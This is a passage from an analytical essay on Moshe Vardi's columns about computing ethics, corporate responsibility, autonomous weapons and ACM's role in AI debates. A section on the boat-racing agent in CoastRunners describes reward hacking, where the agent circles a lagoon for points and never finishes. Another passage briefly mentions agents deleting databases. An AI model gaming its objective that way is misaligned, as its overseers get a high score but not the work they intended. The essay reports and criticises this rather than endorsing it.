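Liability law would make companies pay, but Vardi was also starting to ask about the responsibility of the people who work for them. In March 2022, his column *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior* called surveillance capitalism legal, enormously profitable and unethical. He based the ethical judgment on the ACM Code of Ethics, which requires computing professionals to consistently support the public good. Three years earlier he had thought the word "unethical" misguided, and he did not mention the change. AI is involved because machine learning matches people with advertisements and chooses what will keep them on the site.

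Vardi asked about the leaders of such firms, not yet about whether an ordinary programmer should take a job at one. Anyone who nominates a candidate for an ACM award has to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate has not broken the Code, and he wondered how that could apply to people who run companies with unethical business models. He also recalled Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and left abruptly in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google names off it. Google then fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading member of the team. Both cases suggest that a company's ethicists have little power once their findings affect its business.

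By March 2023 Vardi was blaming the whole profession. Companies and governments were then publishing principles for "Responsible AI". Communications of the ACM summarised his column "Who Is Responsible Around Here?" as a plea to stop using that phrase and a call for computing professionals to accept responsibility themselves. In a talk from the same period, *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, he argued that corporations follow profit and people build the machines, so "we should expect people to act ethically". He compared himself to the boy in the novel *Ender's Game*, who thinks he is winning a computer game and then learns that he has destroyed a real planet. He also held academics responsible, since they educate the engineers and do much of the underlying research. The talk ends by repeating the Code, which is not much help to an engineer facing a difficult decision.

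In *An Introduction to Responsible AI*, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, rejects the terms "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" but defends "responsible AI" as the name of a field that includes governance and regulation. He and Vardi disagree mostly about wording, but Vardi's worry is practical, because a phrase that describes the product makes it easy to forget who made it. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* similarly accuses AI companies of leaving it to users to behave responsibly with tools that may not be safe.

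If everyone in computing is responsible, however, it is hard to hold anyone in particular to account. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022) reports interviews with 27 AI engineers, who often did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to answer. They were building modules that many other people would work on before there was a product. The problem has grown now that AI agents act on live systems. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) mention agents that delete databases and advise patients, under laws not written with agents in mind. A general call to accept responsibility does not settle who answers for a deleted database, but under Vardi's liability proposal at least someone would.

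### Blood on whose hands?

Vardi put the charge most strongly in his January 2024 column, *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!* He began with Twitter, where hate speech surged after Elon Musk took over and fired most of the staff who kept banned content off the site. Vardi wrote that the problem was much bigger than Twitter and turned to Myanmar, where the army and armed locals massacred Rohingya Muslims in 2017. Amnesty International has accused Facebook's owner, Meta, of contributing substantially to the abuses by amplifying hatred of the Rohingya and ignoring people who begged it to stop. Vardi's next example was the suicide rate among American children aged 10 to 14, which nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017. He noted that Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007 and Facebook released an app for it a year later, and asked whether this was a coincidence.

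That may well be partly true. But two things can rise in the same decade without sharing a cause, and few ten-year-olds owned an iPhone in its early years. Vardi also quoted an internal Facebook document, released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which said the company made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. That figure came from girls who already felt bad about their bodies, so it is less sweeping than it sounds, but it is still worrying. The evidence on Myanmar is better because it describes how the harm happened and includes warnings that the company received. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough there.

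Vardi concluded that all computing professionals should accept responsibility. When theodp (2024) posted this conclusion to Slashdot in *Blaming Social Media, ACM Publication Argues Computing 'Has Blood On Its Hands'*, one reader said it was like blaming axe manufacturers for axe murderers. Others wanted the headline to name Meta or capitalism. The axe comparison fails for Meta, which, unlike an axe manufacturer, keeps running its product while people use it and chooses what each user sees. It works better for the many programmers who have never worked on social media. Vardi's evidence is about social media and smartphones, and his only explanation for why someone who writes payroll software shares the blame is that the whole field valued efficiency too highly.

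One reader defended Vardi with examples of harmful features that somebody had agreed to write, including code that allegedly disabled Polish trains after an independent workshop had serviced them. The manufacturer denies the allegation. Another reader replied that managers make such decisions and that a programmer who refuses will lose their job.

### What Vardi took back in 2025

A year later, Vardi took up that reply in his January 2025 column, *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*. He withdrew his 2019 claim that computing has no ethics crisis, but still thought he had been right to call for laws and regulation. He changed his mind because his anxiety about computing's harms had risen dramatically, as five years of columns showed, and because workers at the big technology companies did not seem to be asking themselves hard questions.

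Vardi changed his mind about less than the new column's title suggests. In 2019 he argued that companies will not give up legal profits for ethical reasons, and nothing in the new column contradicts this. The earlier column did not discuss employees, who can quit. Oddly, the only sentence he quotes from it is its call for public policy, which he still supports. He leaves out the claim he had plainly abandoned, that ethical criticism of the companies is misguided.

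Vardi's answer to whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech was "It depends." As an extreme case he gave tobacco companies, and he thinks most people would agree that working for them is unethical. His test case was Uber under its co-founder Travis Kalanick, when the company dodged regulations and sexual harassment was rife. Vardi wrote that many employees knew but stayed, and that a whistleblower leaked the company's files only in 2022. He overlooks Susan Fowler, an Uber engineer who left and publicly described the harassment in February 2017. Kalanick resigned that June. Fowler's case supports Vardi's argument better than the 2022 leak does, because it shows that one employee's conscience can have an effect.

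Readers disagreed about almost all of it in the discussion that followed theodp's *Communications of the ACM Asks*. Several rejected the comparison with tobacco, since technology also does much good. One proposed asking whether harming customers is a core part of the business, which is a more useful test than "it depends". By that test, the reader thought it wrong to work for Facebook but saw less of a problem with Dell, whose computers people may happen to misuse. Others said that workers have to eat, but that excuse is weak for this group. Vardi had told Communications of the ACM in 2023 that new graduates in Silicon Valley probably start on higher pay than an assistant professor with a doctorate.

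Vardi suspects that the salaries explain the silence, and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. But he offers no evidence of what workers ask themselves, and the interviews with the 27 engineers point to a more mundane explanation, that each of them sees only a small part of the product.

Some people expect more from professional ethics than Vardi does, provided that professionals have the power to act on it. One Slashdot reader wanted a union that could strike. Another pointed out that engineers in older fields often have formal responsibility for their work and the authority to stop a dangerous project, while programmers usually have neither. Baecker (2022), in *A Call to Action*, urged people in technology to speak up and also called for regulation and the break-up of the largest companies.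 Vardi has put his own effort into teaching. Although he expressed doubts about ethics courses in 2019, he helped design one at Rice, in which students write an essay on their professional responsibility instead of sitting a final exam. Some wrote, in effect, that they had been blind and now could see, but the essays don't show whether the course affected where they went to work.

### The boat that never finished the race

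In January 2026 Vardi returned to the companies, this time with an analogy from AI. *Techno-Optimism, Techno-Pessimism, and Techno-Realism* (Vardi, 2026) drew on an experiment that OpenAI had published in December 2016, in which researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress round it. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, so they used the score as the reward function, the number that a learning system tries to maximise. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

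Vardi compares Silicon Valley to that boat, with profit as the score. Society wants useful technology and lets companies earn money on the assumption that the two go together, which they often do. But a company that can earn more by keeping people angry and online will do that instead, just as the boat stayed in its lagoon. A Slashdot reader had made much the same point in 2022 about algorithms whose owners program them only to maximise revenue.

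Vardi's example of a company is also OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to raise money, and in October 2025 it turned that arm into a for-profit public benefit corporation, in which the original non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board. Vardi concludes that AI can serve the common good only if the incentives behind it change, a position he calls techno-realism.

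Vardi was arguing with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and co-authors, whose article in the same month he found too optimistic. They want AI practitioners to work consciously for the common good, and they propose goals. Vardi objects that good intentions will not withstand the profit motive. OpenAI is fair evidence for that, since few companies have started with better intentions. But Cuéllar and co-authors also suggest prizes and research centres, which are incentives too, though small compared with the sums that investors are putting into AI.

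The analogy holds best on the question of blame. The fault lay with the researchers who chose the wrong score, not with the boat, so they had to change the score. Vardi likewise wants legislators to change what is profitable, which restates his 2019 argument.

The boat comparison fits OpenAI less well. The boat's reward was faulty from the start, whereas OpenAI began with a good goal and added a worse one because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. A company that reforms alone may just lose its investors, so the remedy has to be rules that bind all companies. The researchers also knew they wanted a boat that finished the race, but voters and governments do not agree on what AI is for, so they have not defined a result for the law to reward.

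Unlike the boat, companies can also influence the score. Vardi wrote in 2019 that the industry had lobbied successfully against regulation for decades, so the legislators he relies on to correct the incentives are under pressure from the companies that profit from those incentives. But a company's employees can see that it is going in circles. They can object, leak documents or leave, as Haugen and Fowler did, and have sometimes given legislators the evidence they needed.

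## What has Vardi asked ACM to do, and how have ACM and its members responded?

Vardi has mostly asked ACM to hold a discussion about AI, and seldom to take a side. He hosted such a discussion himself in 2015, while he still edited Communications of the ACM.

### The debate over killer robots

In July 2015 more than 1,000 AI researchers and others signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. By December it had over 20,000 signatures, and Vardi printed a debate about it alongside his own editorial, *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It was realistic for a society like ACM to take a position. Stephen Goose, who argued for the ban in an essay that Human Rights Watch (2015) also published, wrote that several professional associations were moving towards votes on the question.

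Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, had already raised the issue with AI researchers that January in his *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He wanted a treaty banning the weapons before anyone built them, citing the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which the United States had at first opposed. He argued that a ban stigmatises a weapon, so even countries that don't sign tend to comply. He expected armies to break milder rules, such as limits on where they may use the weapon, under the pressure of battle.

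Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued against a ban in Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*. He wrote that human soldiers regularly commit atrocities and that machines might eventually do better. A robot feels no anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Arkin wanted a moratorium while researchers found out whether such weapons could save civilians, followed by regulation limiting them to narrow missions such as countering snipers.

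Vardi backed neither Goose nor Arkin. He argued against Goose that "autonomous" is vague, and that modern battles mix human and machine decisions so thoroughly that it is nearly impossible to say which caused a death. He argued against Arkin that weapons designers mainly try to make weapons more lethal and would treat protecting civilians as a minor goal at best. He ended by welcoming the debate because, as far as he knew, the computing-research community had never before publicly addressed such a serious issue.

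In the 1980s, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American campaigning group, opposed President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In December 1985, Communications itself printed David Parnas's argument that nobody could ever trust the shield's software.

Vardi's argument that "autonomous" is vague is also weaker than it looks. He pointed out that in the film *The Terminator* a computer network called Skynet chooses the victim and the killer robot only carries out the order, so the robot isn't autonomous. But the letter was about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and Skynet and its robot together do that. A word can be unclear in borderline cases and still cover the clear ones, and courts routinely apply terms like "reasonable care".

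Bjarte Østvold, a reader in Oslo, thought the ACM Code of Ethics had already answered the question, since under it members should contribute to human well-being and avoid harm. He asked members to consider whether they should work on weapons at all. The Code doesn't settle the matter, because Arkin could reply that his robots were also meant to avoid harm. Østvold made a better point when he argued that Arkin's reasons apply equally well to automatic safeguards on weapons that humans control. Vardi later used the Code similarly, to argue against surveillance capitalism.

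### "Convenor and moderator"

In March 2020 Vardi titled a column with ACM's motto, "Advancing Computing as a Science & Profession", and added "But to What End?". Latella recommended the column to an Italian mailing list in *Moshe Vardi*. Vardi made his most direct request to the professional societies four years later, in "Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?" (Communications of the ACM, July 2024).

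Vardi started from a survey of thousands of AI researchers published that January. Human extinction often dominates discussion of AI's risks, but the researchers were also deeply worried about false information, the manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control and growing inequality. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks should have a higher priority. Vardi noted that the survey had drawn criticism but thought its main message was too important to ignore.

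He then searched for the word "risk" in the call for papers of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest AI conferences, and found it in a warning that papers breaking certain requirements "risk being removed without consideration". This is weak evidence, since researchers who study AI's dangers often describe their subject as safety or fairness. Vardi acknowledged that NeurIPS has its own code of ethics and may send a paper for ethical review.

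He argued that the problem, like climate change, needs collective action, which the AI community is too fragmented to organise. ACM has a special interest group on AI, but the group sponsors no major AI conference or journal. Vardi wrote of a general sense that ACM let itself "lose" AI many years ago. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one large conference, and a separate society runs another, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Attempts to bring the two together have failed. Machine learning has outgrown both, and NeurIPS, which belongs to another organisation, drew more than 13,000 people in 2023.

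Vardi thought the gap between universities and companies was even deeper. Academics are comfortable with the ACM Code, while industrial researchers typically work for firms that put profit first. Those firms also have far more data and computing power than academics do, and the research budgets of the six largest are far bigger than what governments spend on computing research.

Vardi proposed picking up the "baton of social responsibility" that CPSR left behind when it dissolved in 2013. He wanted one of the professional societies to act as "convenor and moderator" of a community-wide conversation about the future of AI. He didn't say which society, or what its participants should decide.

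This is a small remedy for the problem he describes. Governments have met every year since 1995, except in 2020, to discuss the climate, but emissions have mostly kept rising because burning fuel is still profitable. By Vardi's account of the profit motive, industrial researchers would return from the conversation to employers whose incentives had not changed. CPSR is also an odd model for a moderator. Its members joined because they agreed with its campaigns, whereas many people join ACM for its conferences and papers.

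Two readers commented on the magazine's website. One disagreed that AI had stopped overpromising. The other, Norberto Patrignani, a former CPSR member who teaches computer ethics at the Polytechnic of Turin, wanted to restart the organization "today" and offered to join a team if anyone formed one.

### A crisis of money

In 2025 Vardi turned to cuts in American research funding. His May column, "Big Tech, You Need Academia. Speak Up!", urged technology companies to defend universities. A Dutch reader replied in Communications of the ACM that the reasoning was valid but beside the point, because the attack on academia had not come from sane reasoning. Later that year Vardi, James Larus, Eric Horvitz and Margaret Martonosi wrote the introduction to the magazine's *Special Issue* (2025) on federal funding, which traced major technologies to publicly funded research. The magazine was openly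 siding with its academic readers, whose livelihoods depended on that funding.

That November, Vardi (2025) wrote in *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis* that academic computing was losing research money and foreign students while companies came to dominate AI research. Silicon Valley was spending tens of billions of dollars pursuing AGI, while American academic research faced what Communications of the ACM summarised as "a severe drought". Vardi compared this with earlier speculative booms and collapses in computing.

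In 2024, Vardi used the word "crisis" for what AI might do to society and the profession's failure to respond. By 2025, he was using it mostly for what was happening to computer science departments. The two are connected, because researchers who depend on companies for money are less free to criticise them, but professors who ask for more public money are not asking anyone to restrain AI.

### Twenty doctoral students

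Vardi's "Whither Computing?" (Communications of the ACM, July 2026) describes both worries. He had recently met 20 doctoral students who wondered whether they had been right to choose computer science. Research grants pay their stipends, so the funding cuts affect them directly. They also expected fewer undergraduates to enrol, which would mean fewer teaching assistantships now and fewer academic jobs later.

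Vardi thinks this slump has a different cause from the one after the dot-com crash, when enrolments also plunged but the field recovered. This time, he argues, coding agents are changing the work itself. Computing used to disrupt other trades, such as travel agents, "but now we have disrupted ourselves," he wrote. Senior developers tell him "gushingly" how productive the agents make them, but he asks how anyone will become a senior developer if the junior jobs disappear.

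The job figures Vardi cites don't fully support his argument. Vacancies for software developers on the American job site Indeed peaked around mid-2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so coding agents can't have started the decline. But coding agents may well be prolonging it for beginners, as payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest.

The students were also uneasy about the discipline. Half of American adults say the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Vardi wrote that in the early 2000s people thought computing had poor prospects, but now they think the industry has become "evil", a change he calls "envillainization". He found it deplorable, though not shocking, that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been the target of two violent attacks in April.

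Vardi asked ACM's incoming leaders for a "deep conversation", modelled on the offshoring task force, about what ACM's motto now means for education, research and the profession. The task force is an awkward model because labour economists could answer its question with data. A committee could spend a year discussing what it means to advance computing and never find out whether its answer was wrong. Vardi's question about where senior developers will come from would suit a task force much better.

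### A society or a publisher?

In the same issue, Larus, the magazine's editor-in-chief, questioned whether ACM could still lead such a conversation. In "Wither ACM? Publish and Perish?" he recalled joining as a student because ACM represented the profession he wanted to belong to, but he no longer feels the same ties. Membership has not grown in three decades while computing has grown explosively, and he argued that ACM has turned from a professional society into a publisher. He wrote that ACM rarely takes positions on important topics and that the few it has published have not influenced public debate. He had not seen ACM mentioned in "the recent furious debates about the future of AI".

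As evidence, he cited ACM's 2024 revenue of $25.2 million. Membership brought in $1.4 million (6 percent), and the Digital Library, ACM's online archive of papers, brought in $19.3 million (77 percent). He wrote that ACM would go out of business if it stopped publishing, but that its budget would hardly suffer if every member left, although it would lose the volunteers who produce its journals and conferences.

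Larus's percentages probably exaggerate his case. Crick (2026) gives ACM's membership as 103,009 in *New role*, and the July issue lists annual dues of $99, or $42 for students. Even if every member paid the student rate, dues would come to about $4.3 million, three times Larus's figure, and discounts are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Larus took the numbers from an article on the finances of ACM's publications, so they may well leave out much of ACM's other income. But he is right that the Digital Library brings in more than dues, which would raise only about half as much even if every member paid the full $99.

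Larus asked members either to accept that ACM is a publisher or to decide how to make it a professional society again. Most of the members he had spoken with preferred the second option, but they had no shared idea of what a professional society should be.

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who sits on the magazine's news board, went further in Computational Complexity's *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026). He wrote that ACM has not been a true professional society for a long time. It holds no annual meeting for the whole field, and another body, the Computing Research Association, takes the lead on research and brings department heads together. Fortnow thought that this had worked well while computing was growing, but that AI is now forcing the field to rethink its research, publishing and teaching. He wished ACM's new president luck but did not suggest what she should do.

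One commenter on Fortnow's post praised Larus and wasn't sure whether their own ACM membership had expired. Another feared that AI could cause ACM to fold, worried about its staff, and approved of its decision to make its papers free to read despite the lost income. A third thought that decision had handed ACM's intellectual property to the AI companies, and signed off "RIP ACM". None of them addressed Vardi's proposal for a conversation.

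### What ACM has done about AI

ACM does publish positions on AI, so Larus is too harsh in one respect. In 2017 its American policy committee issued seven principles for algorithms that make decisions about people, including a right to challenge the result. In 2022 ACM's international Technology Policy Council endorsed a longer set. In 2023 the council published principles for generative AI, under which people should be able to keep their data out of a system's training and providers should keep a public record of the system's errors.

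Vardi's claim about influence is better supported. The American committee made its boldest statement on 30 June 2020, calling for an immediate suspension of facial recognition wherever the technology could foreseeably violate people's rights. But IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all stopped or restricted sales to the police earlier that month, so the committee's call did not prompt those decisions.

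ACM also held its first AI Leadership Summit, in Atlanta from 30 August to 2 September 2026. A full-page advertisement for it ran between Larus's editorial and Vardi's column, but neither man mentioned the summit. It was close to what Vardi had requested in 2024. ACM promised discussion of governance, ethics and the future of work, leading to "shared understanding and practical pathways". The program included a governance session with the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy and a panel called "The Future of CS". *ACM AI Leadership Summit 2026* (wal.sh, 2026) reports that 141 doctoral students applied for a day of mentoring, so Vardi's 20 were not the only ones looking for guidance.

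The July summit's programme also fell short of his request. It consisted of talks and panels, with no session for drafting recommendations. The listed speakers included people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Vardi considers the gap between academia and industry the deepest in the field, so the summit left out people he most needs to reach.

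Elisa Bertino, a security researcher at Purdue, chaired the summit's organising committee and became ACM's president on 1 July. When she was elected secretary/treasurer in 2020, she already wanted ACM to be a leading voice on AI and data ethics, according to Purdue University's *Bertino Elected as ACM Officer*. As president, she plans to make ACM a stronger "trusted global voice in computing", expand mentoring for people early in their careers, and widen access to research, according to Purdue University's *Elisa Bertino elected as ACM President* (2026). Mentoring would help Vardi's doctoral students, but the plans don't include a task force. Vardi also asked what ACM's mission now is. ACM's new chief executive, Alison Derbenwick Miller, who spent more than 30 years at Oracle, said in Compare the Cloud's *ACM Names Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO* that the mission "has never been more important".

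### Should ACM take sides?

ACM has good reasons to be cautious. More than half of its members live outside the United States, under governments that disagree about AI, and they did not join to support a political programme. Larus himself asks how a society can represent the views of a worldwide constituency. The weapons debate shows the difficulty, because Goose and Arkin both wanted to protect civilians but reached opposite conclusions. A statement that every member could accept may have little content, and a stronger one could drive members away without changing what any company does.

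These objections do not rule out every position. ACM already holds its members to a Code of Ethics, which is a position on how they should behave, and in 2025 its magazine defended public research funding without waiting for a worldwide consensus. The national press covered ACM's offshoring study in 2006, probably because the task force reported findings as well as opinions.

In the survey that Vardi cited in 2024, AI researchers broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserves a higher priority. ACM could start by pressing governments and its own conferences for that now. The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should advance, so a demand from ACM for a slowdown would divide the people it hopes to lead. Prioritizing risk research would not address the profit motive, though, which Vardi considers the main problem.
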